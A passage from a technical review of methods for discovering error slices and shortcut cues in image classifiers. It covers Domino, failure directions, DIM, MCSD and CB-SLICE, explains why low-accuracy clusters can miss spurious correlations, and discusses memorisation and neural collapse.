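The researchers then planted a cue by making black hair more common among smiling people in the training set and less common among the others. The new network was 93% accurate on the test data, so its overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem. But in the clusters at the top of UDIS's list, the heatmaps highlighted the region around the hair. UDIS also found a cluster of people in hats, whose images probably lack the label "black hair". The researchers hadn't planted a correlation with hats, but the network seems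 to have learned one through the hair.

The third experiment used MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. One photograph can have several labels, so UDIS took one category at a time and clustered only the images in which the network had predicted that category. Every error in these clusters is therefore a false alarm. For "cup", the top cluster contained images with a screen, and for "bed", the network had labelled many teddy bears as beds. Networks make a similar error when they label empty bird feeders as hummingbirds.

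The evidence for UDIS consists of example clusters and heatmaps. Krishnakumar and colleagues do not report how often it recovers a known cue. They acknowledge that a cluster may have low accuracy for reasons other than a shortcut, and that UDIS cannot find a spurious correlation that does not lower test accuracy.

### Domino

UDIS considers accuracy only after clustering the images, so a cluster that mixes a few exceptions with many ordinary images may have too high an accuracy to be noticed. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number often fails to fix this, probably because the other numbers outweigh it.

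Their method, Domino, is a mixture model that represents the errors separately. It starts from CLIP embeddings, which it first reduces to 128 numbers with PCA. Each slice j has a share of the images, a Gaussian distribution for the embedding z, a set of probabilities for the true label y, and another set for the predicted label ŷ. Domino adjusts all of these to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

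The number γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose two slices are the same size and fit an image's embedding and label equally well, but the classifier predicts "landbird" for 80% of the first slice and 10% of the second. If the classifier also predicts "landbird" for this image, the odds favour the first slice by 8 to 1 when γ = 1 and by about a billion to 1 when γ = 10. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the slices do not contain enough errors.

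Domino also uses the errors to choose its starting point, filling each initial slice with images from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts the images for each combination of true and predicted label. After fitting 25 slices, it returns the ones whose labels and predictions differ most, measured by Σ |p̂ − p| over the classes, where p is the fraction of the slice labeled as a class and p̂ is the fraction predicted as that class. If 90% of a slice are waterbirds but the classifier predicts waterbird for only 20%, the difference is |0.2 − 0.9| + |0.8 − 0.1| = 1.4.

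Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It takes the mean embedding of the slice, subtracts the mean embedding of the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the result.

UDIS and Domino cluster across classes, whereas GEORGE clusters within each class. But when Domino uses a large γ and is initialized from the confusion matrix, its slices also tend to stay within one class, each containing images with one true label and one predicted label, such as waterbirds misclassified as landbirds.

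### Precision at k

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared methods by precision at k, the proportion of the k images most typical of a discovered slice that belong to a known slice, with k = 10. If Domino returns a slice and seven of its ten most typical images show waterbirds on land, the precision at 10 for that known slice is 0.7. When a method returns several slices, only the best match counts, so scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.7. The measure suits a user who looks at the first few images, but it ignores the rest of the slice.

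The researchers built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a trained classifier and at least one known slice on which its accuracy was more than 10 points lower. The slices were of three types:

- **Rare slices** are subclasses that make up only 1–10% of their class.
- **Correlation slices** consist of the exceptions to a correlation, such as pneumothorax without a chest drain and healthy lungs with one. They account for 706 of the settings.
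- **Noisy label slices** are subclasses with an unusual number of wrong labels.

Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, its mean precision at 10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE's clustering algorithm with the same embeddings.

However, Domino did worse on correlation slices, the type that matters most for shortcuts, than a baseline that split the images by the cells of the confusion matrix. When the held-out set contains enough exceptions, most of the errors in a cell come from them, as in the 89% example above, and clustering may add little. But the baseline leaves the user to work out what the misclassified images have in common. Domino's descriptions help with this, since the correct name of the slice (or a synonym) was its first choice for 41.0% of the correlation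 slices in photographs and among its first ten for 55.4%.

Across all the trained classifiers for photographs, CLIP embeddings beat the classifiers' own by nearly 15 points, but the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that relies on a cue has to encode it, so its own embedding is likely to separate images by that cue.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could create a false sense of security, because it can miss slices on which a model is failing.

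### One direction of failure per class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict from an image's CLIP embedding whether the original classifier had got the image right. An SVM finds the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. Let zᵢ be the embedding of held-out image i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the classifier was right and −1 if it was wrong. The SVM chooses a direction w and a constant b to minimise

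½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(wᵀzᵢ + b))

The first term is smaller when the margin is wider. The second penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. For a correctly classified image, the penalty is 0 when wᵀz + b is 1.5, 0.7 when it is 0.3, and 1.5 when it is −0.5. C sets the balance between the two terms. Jain and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, testing each option on images left out of the fit.

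The value wᵀz + b then ranks all images of the class from hardest (most negative) to easiest, much like the rankings by spuriosity. Because the SVM is limited to one linear direction, it must capture what the errors have in common and cannot fit each one separately. How well it predicts errors on held-out images indicates how consistent the failure is.

In the main test, Jain and colleagues trained a network to classify CelebA faces as old or young, using a training set with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. The network was 90–92% accurate on the two common groups but only 54–57% on old women and young men. These two groups made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. The SVMs' cross-validation scores rose when the researchers strengthened the planted correlation.

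The held-out set in this experiment contained equal numbers from all four groups. When the held-out set had the same imbalance as the training data, the SVMs had fewer exceptions to learn from, but they still identified gender and found the exceptions better than ranking by the classifier's confidence did.

The directions also led to plausible cues in ordinary datasets. On ImageNet, they pointed to the colour of a red wolf's coat and to the person holding a tench, a fish that anglers like to pose with. But a classifier can also fail consistently for reasons unrelated to a cue. When Jain and colleagues removed most of one subclass from each broad class of CIFAR-100, the caption closest to the direction of failure named that subclass in 80% of the classes.

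In chest X-rays, the causes can be hard to tell apart. Among images labelled as free of effusion (fluid around the lungs), those taken with the X-ray source in front of the patient, known as AP images, made up 38% of the class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. These figures imply an error rate of about 18% on AP images and 9% on the others. The usual position requires a patient to stand, so AP images tend to show sicker people, and the classifier may have used the position as a sign of illness. But AP images are also less clear, which could also explain the errors. One could test the two explanations on patients who do have an effusion. The classifier should be better at recognising effusion in their AP images if it uses the shortcut, and worse if the problem is image quality.

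Jain and colleagues used CLIP because the classifier's own embeddings worked less well. They suggest that a network may memorise the few images of old women in its training set, which would make the embeddings of those images differ from those of old women in the test set.

### Several weak subgroups in one class

A ResNet-18 trained on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 was 54.6% accurate on aquatic mammals overall, but only 34% on beavers and 37% on whales. Beavers and whales do not look much alike, so a single direction per class cannot describe both.

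Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, addressed this with a method called DIM, which also works within each class. It describes every image by its CLIP embedding x and by a second vector z, which records whether the classifier was right, its output score and its loss. DIM then uses partial least squares, a relative of PCA that looks for variation shared between two sets of measurements:

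1. Find the unit vectors w and h that maximise the average of (wᵀx)(hᵀz) over the images of the class.
2. Subtract from x and z the parts that these two scores predict.
3. Repeat with what is left until there are enough directions.
4. Assign each held-out image to the direction on which it scores highest, and measure the classifier's accuracy on each of the resulting groups. The least accurate groups are the candidates.

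If z contained only the correctness of each prediction, the first w would point along the difference between the mean embeddings of the errors and the correct predictions. *LADDER* uses this difference, according to the review of slice discovery in *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models. *LADDER* then retrieves sentences that match the difference to find which attribute the misclassified images lack.

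Zhang and colleagues tested whether each method found the subclasses with the lowest accuracy. The table gives the percentage found.

| Dataset | Domino | Failure directions | DIM | DIM with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| BREEDS | 38.4 | 46.1 | 61.5 | 53.8 |

The last column shows DIM with ordinary PCA in place of partial least squares. PCA finds its directions without any information about errors, but this version still beat both earlier methods. Assuming the CIFAR-100 test covered the two weakest subclasses in each of the 20 classes, DIM found 23 of the 40 and the PCA version found 21. Most of DIM's advantage here therefore seems to come from splitting each class along several directions rather than from using errors to choose them. Using errors made a bigger difference to how closely the directions matched CLIP's embeddings of the subclass names.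 On CIFAR-100, the average similarity was 23.0% for DIM and 10.8% for the PCA version.

These tests used real subclasses, and the researchers assumed that the number of subclasses was known. To study spurious cues, Zhang and colleagues used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes where such cues are strong. They masked the object in each image instead of ranking the groups by ordinary accuracy. If the model still classified the image correctly, they took this as a sign that it was using something else. The weak points they identified included the presence of people and horizontal bars for "balance beam", and of snow and dogs for "dog sled".

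### Coherence as part of the search

Most of the newer work tries to make the groups easier to interpret. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, wrote this aim directly into the search. They link each held-out image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, then choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each image to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

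Here lᵢ is the loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The weights can add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset. Suppose the method can pick two of four images, with losses of 3, 2.9, 2 and 2, and the last two are each other's neighbours. With λ = 0, it picks the first two. With λ = 1, the first two score 5.9 and the last two score 4 + 2 = 6, so it picks the pair that looks alike.

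Yu and colleagues compared this method, MCSD, with Domino and with Spotlight, an earlier algorithm that looks for dense regions of high loss. They used 886 settings from the public version of Domino's benchmark. The table gives precision at 10 in percent.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
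| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

The comparison omits the confusion-matrix baseline that had beaten Domino on correlation slices, so it does not show whether MCSD would also beat that baseline.

On CelebA, Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to each class separately. In the blond class, it found a slice whose sampled images all showed men. Accuracy on this slice was 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for the whole class. Spotlight found a slice with even lower accuracy, 26.3%, but its images had less in common. On chest X-rays from another collection, the images sampled from the slice of ill patients were all frontal views, while those from the slice of healthy patients were all side views. The classifier was calling some frontal views healthy and some side views ill, as it would if it used the view as a shortcut.

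Yu and colleagues also object to precision at k, because it does not count real failures that nobody has labelled. They propose measuring how densely the images in a slice are linked to one another. This measure needs no labels, but it favours MCSD, which maximises the same quantity.

Two other recent methods change what counts as a slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) replaces fixed membership with a score for how well an image fits a stated hypothesis, and looks for hypotheses where errors increase steadily with the score. This suits cues that vary by degree. *GH-ESD* also extends the search from whole images to single objects within them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) adds medical reports and patient data to the images, which can help with attributes that are hard to recognise from pixels alone.

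### Clustering only the errors

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the misclassified images, with all classes together. The method requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "lake" or "medium size", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. It selects the concepts with the most influence on the misclassified images, then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the network's scores for those concepts.

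The table shows results for one version of this network on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog images in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Each cell gives precision at 10, followed by the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the matching known group.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.69 |
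| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.70 / 0.51 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.76 |

Precision at 10 can greatly overstate how much of a slice belongs to the right group. In Domino's result on Waterbirds, about seven of the ten most typical images belonged to the right group, but only 17% of the whole slice did.

CB-SLICE has two advantages in this comparison. Like any method that clusters only errors, it starts with a set in which the exceptions are much more common than in the dataset as a whole. Konforti and colleagues consider this the likely reason for its success. Its labelled concepts also included the background, so on Waterbirds it did not have to find an unlabelled cue, although finding such cues is one of the main attractions of slice discovery.

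In return, it can show more precisely what went wrong. The network classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. In one slice of misclassified landbirds, the network had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of birds with that label are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% for those in front of a lake. The errors in this slice came from the background combined with a mistake about the bird's size.

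## Why low-accuracy clusters can conceal a shortcut

A search for low-accuracy clusters finds a shortcut only if the classifier gets many of the exceptions wrong and the clustering puts those exceptions together. An invented example shows how much depends on the clustering. Suppose a classifier that relies partly on water labels 1,000 images of waterbirds:

| Images | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
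| Ordinary, on water | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Partly hidden, on water | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| On land | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

UDIS flags clusters with less than two thirds of the overall accuracy, so the limit here is 62.7%. The same 40 land images can end up in clusters with very different accuracies:

| Cluster | Right | Accuracy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 on land | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | yes |
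| 40 on land and 60 partly hidden | 58 of 100 | 58.0% | yes |
| 5 on land and 50 ordinary (eight such clusters) | 51 of 55 | 92.7% | no |

Most people looking through the first cluster would notice the background. The second cluster also falls below the limit, but 60 of its 100 images show water, so someone looking through them may correctly conclude that the classifier has trouble with hidden birds and still miss the shortcut. The eight mixed clusters are above the limit, so they aren't flagged. Much less mixing would have the same effect, since adding 26 ordinary images to the 40 on land lifts the accuracy just above the limit.

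Clustering only the errors would help less than one might expect. The classifier makes 60 errors, and only 24 of them are on land.

There are six main reasons why such a search can miss or disguise a shortcut, and better clustering would remove only some of them.

### Shortcuts that give the right answer

The shortcut helps with most of the birds on water. The classifier may recognise many of the 900 ordinary birds by the water alone, but their clusters have about 98% accuracy, so a filter that keeps only low-accuracy clusters discards them. Krishnakumar and colleagues note that a spurious correlation can even improve a model's measured performance.

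In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) cluster images from a dataset where most of the birds are on grass. Their clusters include birds in water, birds at sunset and birds on grass. The classifier was right about every validation image in the grass cluster, and the researchers note that a user can therefore easily discard it. Discarding it suits their purpose of finding the exceptions, but it is the only one of these three clusters that shows the cue.

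How much can a network use a shortcut before its accuracy gives this away? Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, studied this with a method called Segment Attribution Tables. For each image, they compute an attribution map A and use a second model to outline named regions, such as "mane" or "hooves". The score of a region with Z pixels is its average attribution,

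ā = (1/Z) Σ A(x, y), summed over the pixels of the region.

They rank the regions of each image by the absolute value of ā and average the ranks over many images. Because the regions have names, a watermark counts as the same region whichever corner it appears in.

In one experiment, networks were trained to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. Each network was trained on a different proportion of marked zebras. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebras carried it, but accuracy stayed fairly stable until the proportion passed 25%. At that point the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, yet the network was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate on a test set with watermarks than on the same images without them. With more watermarks in training, the difference eventually reached 50 points, and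 the network classified every marked image as a zebra and every unmarked one as a horse.

That network classified every image in the marked test set correctly, so only the zebras in it can have had watermarks. The 3.6-point difference must therefore come entirely from the zebras, which were half of the images, so accuracy was about 7 points lower on unmarked zebras than on marked ones. That gap is far too small for a two-thirds cutoff to detect.

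This is good evidence that a network can use a shortcut without producing a low-accuracy cluster, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. Below 25%, the main sign of the shortcut is the attribution, and Anders and colleagues found that relevance on an artefact does not always mean the artefact has much effect. The test also included no watermarked horse images, where the shortcut would have done the most harm. The tables could show the watermark only because Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" in their list of twelve regions, which limits the tables as a detection method.

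### Exceptions that the network has memorised

If the 1,000 waterbirds were training images, the classifier might get all of them right, and then no cluster would fall below the limit.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) explains how this happens using a simple model. Each example has a core feature that defines its class, a spurious feature, and some features unique to that example. The network learns the spurious feature first because its values are larger, and this is enough to fit the majority. Without the unique features, the remaining errors on the exceptions would push the network towards the core feature, and it would then do well on new exceptions. But the network can use the unique features to fit each exception instead, so the training loss reaches zero without the core feature.

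Large networks can reach nearly equal training accuracy on images that follow the shortcut (bias-aligned) and images that contradict it (bias-conflicting). On the symmetric Squares data, Delzer and Bender's network had a worst-group accuracy of 100% in training but 1.8% in testing. Yenamandra and colleagues measured a gap in training accuracy of only 0.1 points between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images after standard training.

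Memorisation can also be partial. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on each group in Waterbirds:

| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

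Accuracy drops by 12 to 13 points from training to testing on the rare groups, but by less than 1.5 points on the common groups. This fits the idea that the network had memorised some of the exceptions. But it still misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in training, so a search of the training set could have found them.

You et al. also looked for where the network stores the exceptions. They zeroed up to three channels, choosing those with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points on the rare groups but by at most 2.2 points on the common ones. Test accuracy on the rare groups remained relatively stable, which suggests these channels had mostly helped with particular training images. *FairDropout* (2025) found a similar pattern on CelebA, where it took fewer neurons to change the prediction for a minority-group image than for a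 majority-group one.

The evidence for memorisation is strong, but a simple remedy is to search held-out images instead of training images, as UDIS and Domino already do. But held-out sets are usually smaller than training sets, so they contain fewer exceptions.

### Clusters that share only a missing cue

The shortcut in Waterbirds is easier to find than many others because birds that aren't on water have trees behind them. Often, a missing cue leaves nothing visible in its place. A horse photograph without a copyright tag, or an image of a benign lesion without a coloured patch, looks ordinary. Someone examining a low-accuracy cluster of these images would have to notice that something is missing, and a heatmap cannot highlight an absent object. They may instead attribute the errors to something visible. In X-rays of untreated pneumothorax, for instance, the collapse is often faint, which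 could reasonably explain the errors, but the classifier may also be relying on the chest drains seen in treated patients.

People can sometimes notice that a feature is missing. The radiologist who worked with Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw that many of the cases the classifier missed had no chest drain. But a machine-learning engineer might not know, as a radiologist does, how common drains are in such patients.

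Experiments with people give some indirect support for this concern. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to use several kinds of explanation to judge whether models relied on spurious signals. None of the explanations helped participants who did not already know what the signal was. Those who did know succeeded only with a method that measures the importance of a chosen concept, and only when the signal was visible, such as a text tag or a striped pattern. A missing cue should be harder to notice, but the study did not test this, and there is less direct evidence for this problem than for the others.

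### Poses, wrong labels and similar classes

In the invented example, the second cluster mixed birds on land with partly hidden birds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) uses CLIP to investigate how often errors have causes other than the background.

They started from CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is meant to contain unusual backgrounds, so people usually read the lower accuracy as a sign that CLIP relies on the background. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by looking for the cause of each error:

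1. Sort the patches of the image into seven clusters by their embeddings, using k-means. One cluster might cover the animal and another the water. (These clusters lie within a single image, unlike the clusters of images discussed so far.)
2. Block CLIP's attention to the patches in one cluster, and measure how far the image's similarity to the predicted class name falls. Repeat this for each cluster.
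3. Divide each drop by the sum of all the drops to get the cluster's importance, and draw the result as a map.
4. Compare the map with outlines of the foreground and background from a segmentation model. If the important regions lie mostly in the background, count the error as background-driven.
5. For the remaining errors, ask GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike. If they do, as with a jaguar and a cheetah, count the error as a confusion between similar classes.

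CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background accounted for only 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. It therefore accounted for errors on 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones, a difference that explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Confusion between similar classes accounted for 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimals as a whole and 46.6% on ImageNet. The flamingos in the hard set may have been difficult to classify because of their poses.

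Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR to separate these causes. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, used an image-editing model to place every object in front of 20 backgrounds, and then changed one other factor at a time. The table shows CLIP's accuracy on four versions of the images, followed by the share of its errors due to each cause.

| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven errors | Similar classes |
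|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| Also upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% |
| Also a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| Also a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

Accuracy is almost the same for new viewpoints and smaller objects, but the share of background-driven errors is twice as high for smaller objects. The errors in two clusters with equally low accuracy can therefore have different causes. Shrinking the object also raised this share in the other 17 models tested, which suggests that models rely more on the background when less of the object is visible.

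These figures probably understate the role of shortcuts. The segmentation model outlines all foreground objects, including distracting ones such as a bucket, so errors caused by these objects do not count as background-driven. The background may also determine which of two similar animals the classifier predicts, even when most of the important regions lie on the animal. The study gives strong evidence that low accuracy has many causes, but only a rough estimate of how many errors come from shortcuts.

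The same maps can explain correct answers, where accuracy alone would not reveal a shortcut. In one photograph, CLIP correctly recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, by relying on the surrounding water.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that, in classes where models did worse on images with strong spurious cues, many of these images had the wrong label or showed several objects. A cluster of such images could have low accuracy even if the classifier's answers were reasonable.

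### Cues learned for another class

A classifier may mislabel waterbirds on land because the water is missing or because the classifier has learned that forest indicates a landbird, and the errors look the same in both cases.

CelebA may contain an example of the second kind. Classifiers often fail on blond men, possibly because they treat "man" as a cue for "not blond" rather than because they associate blond hair with women. BEE, which ranks words by their similarity to a classifier's weights, listed "man" as a cue for "not blond" but found no cue for "blond". A method that looks for keywords in captions of misclassified images gave the same result. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that feminine features do not push the classifier towards either class. If they are right, the errors appear among blond people, but the cue is for "not blond".

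With more classes, the wrong predictions can show where the cue comes from. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* lists the classes that CLIP predicted most often for each background in COVAR. For railway tracks, these were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Neither bullet trains nor freight cars are among COVAR's 33 classes, so every prediction of either one was wrong. CLIP correctly classified an African elephant standing on railway tracks, but when the researchers made the elephant smaller, it predicted "freight car". It also labelled a barn spider on a beach as a crab.

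A search within each true class would have difficulty finding the railway-track shortcut. Only one in twenty images of each class shows tracks, so the errors they cause are scattered over dozens of small groups of elephants, spiders, sofas and other classes. Grouping the images by predicted class, as UDIS did for MS COCO, would put many of these errors together under "freight car".

Accompanying objects can have the same effect as backgrounds. Păduraru and colleagues generated pictures of Mexican hairless dogs, and their classifier recognised 47.5% of those that showed the dog alone. When the dog sat in the lap of a man reading a newspaper, the classifier recognised only 0.9% of the pictures and labelled 36.6% as crossword puzzles.

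These experiments leave little doubt that a cue for one class can cause errors in another, but they do not show how often this happens with ordinary photographs, which seldom contain combinations such as an elephant on railway tracks. Such errors may be common, since Moayeri and colleagues found that most spurious features are also part of another class's definition.

### Too few exceptions in the validation data

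Delzer and Bender's validation sets had 200 images, with only two from each rare group. On the symmetric Camelyon17 data, where the cue is the colour cast of the hospital, their network reached 99% validation accuracy, so it made two errors. The group accuracies imply that both errors came from the same rare group, and that the network classified both images from the other rare group correctly. In the much larger test set, its average accuracy over the four groups was only 55.3%, so it almost certainly misclassified most images from both rare groups. Luck may explain only part of the better validation result, because Delzer and Bender kept the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy. A search of this validation set would have found only two errors, and UDIS could not have formed a cluster from either rare group, since it requires at least five images.

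Even large datasets can have this problem, because what matters is the number of images per class. If 2% of an ImageNet class lacks the usual cue, the chance that all 50 of its validation images have the cue is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least five lack it is about 0.3%.

Păduraru and colleagues argue that error-based methods depend on exceptions to the shortcut, which are plentiful in benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA but rare elsewhere. Much of the evidence for these methods does come from data with many exceptions, such as the Waterbirds test set and the balanced held-out set in Jain and colleagues' main experiment.

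The cue itself can be rare. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training images of one class, then measured how often adding it to test images changed the network's score for that class by more than a set amount. Networks could learn the link from as few as one to three training images. If a cue appeared in three of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, one of the study's datasets, and was equally rare elsewhere, a validation set of 10,000 images would contain no examples of it more than half the time. Accuracy on that set would then be the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

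No clustering method can recover a group that has no images in the data.

### When low accuracy is a good guide

Low-accuracy clusters can still work very well for finding a shortcut when the cue is simple and the held-out set contains enough exceptions. Yenamandra and colleagues compared Domino with Jain and colleagues' failure directions on three datasets, and the table gives the precision at 10.

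| Dataset | Failure directions | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 0.19 | 0.27 |

On Waterbirds, all ten images that Domino ranked highest were exceptions of the right kind. Konforti and colleagues reported a figure of 0.72 for Domino on the same dataset, so the result depends on the setup. NICO++ contains photographs of six classes in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Each class usually appears in one context, which leaves five kinds of exception per class, so using only one failure direction per class was bound to work poorly. Domino can return several slices but did little better. The strength of the correlation does not seem to explain this, since Domino's precision was just as low, at 0.24, when the correlation was 75%.

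Low accuracy was still useful for sorting the slices on NICO++. Yenamandra and colleagues ranked Domino's slices from least to most accurate and checked whether those consisting mainly of exceptions came first. The ranking's average precision was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect order. A high score is easier to reach if most of the slices consist of exceptions, but this one suggests that Domino was worse at separating the different kinds of exception than at detecting that the classifier did badly on them.

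Comparing a low-accuracy cluster with a similar high-accuracy one, as UDIS does, can recover some of what the filter removes. The birds on grass would reappear beside the birds in water, making the difference in background obvious. The comparison also helps when the cue is missing. X-rays without chest drains look unremarkable by themselves, but a user who sees them next to similar X-rays with drains can easily spot the tube. Comparing the mixed cluster of birds on land and partly hidden birds with clearly visible birds on water would reveal differences in both background and visibility, and the user could then measure accuracy separately for each.

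However, a comparison must start from a flagged cluster, so it would not help with the eight mixed clusters at 92.7%. The images alone also may not reveal the important difference. In Krishnakumar and colleagues' experiment with smiling faces, only the heatmaps distinguished the two clusters with artefacts above the head.

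## Exposing the shortcut before clustering

Once a network has memorised the training images that are exceptions to the shortcut, its outputs for them look much like its outputs for other images. Two methods from 2023 avoid this problem by clustering images using a network that has learned little beyond the shortcut. SPARE stops training after a few passes through the training set, while FACTS trains for longer but restricts the network's weights. Both rely on networks' tendency to learn easy cues before harder features.

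### Why easy cues come first

After one epoch on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' network scored almost the same as a rule that uses only the background. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coloured digits, where a network learned the colour rapidly at the start of training and the digit became dominant only later.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains this using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. The kernel's eigenvectors split the labels into separate patterns. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the error along eigenvector i shrinks to e^(−ηλᵢt) of its original size after time t, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the eigenvalue, so the network learns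 patterns with large eigenvalues first.

Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network and data that form Gaussian clusters, such as one for each combination of class and cue. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, cluster k has a share πₖ of the data and a centre at distance mₖ from the origin, and every cluster has variance σ². Then cluster k's eigenvalue, and the size of its weight in the trained network, are

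λₖ = σ² + πₖmₖ² and |wₖ| = πₖmₖ / (σ² + πₖmₖ²)

If m = 1 and σ² = 0.1, with 47.5% of the data in one cluster and 2.5% in another, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125. When the error along the large cluster's direction has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error along the small cluster's direction has fallen only to 37%. After training, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20, so the large cluster still has more influence on the output. If the clusters had no spread, both weights would be 1.

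These proofs cover only linear networks, but the experiments suggest that nonlinear ones behave similarly. In a small convolutional network trained on Waterbirds, the features with the largest eigenvalues responded to the background. On CelebA, they responded to the background and the edges of the face instead of the hair.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a nonlinear two-layer network. Their label depends on whether two inputs differ (the XOR rule), so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the spurious cue, usually equals the label, and the examples where it doesn't are the exceptions. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks on small batches of data, learns the cue first and exponentially fast. If exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of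 inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the bias-aligned examples and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if the cue were absent. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, preliminary experiments suggest that the network eventually learns the rule while retaining the cue.

Some exceptions stand out more than others during training. In the simplified model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the score for the correct label accelerates differently for an aligned image than for an otherwise similar exception, and the difference is proportional to the strength of the cue. A waterbird in front of a few distant trees may therefore be harder to pick out than one in a forest.

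### Neural collapse

Long training could cause a different problem for clustering. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they had classified almost every training image correctly. In three types of network and on seven datasets, the embeddings of each class moved towards a single point, the class mean. If h is the embedding of a training image in class c, and μ_c is the mean of its class, the within-class covariance

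Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images

approaches zero. The class means also become equally far apart, the final layer's weights line up with them, and the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this combination neural collapse.

If the collapse were complete, every waterbird in the training set would have the same embedding and there would be nothing to cluster. In practice, some variation remains. Researchers measure collapse by comparing Σ_W with the covariance between the class means, Σ_B:

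NC₁ = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

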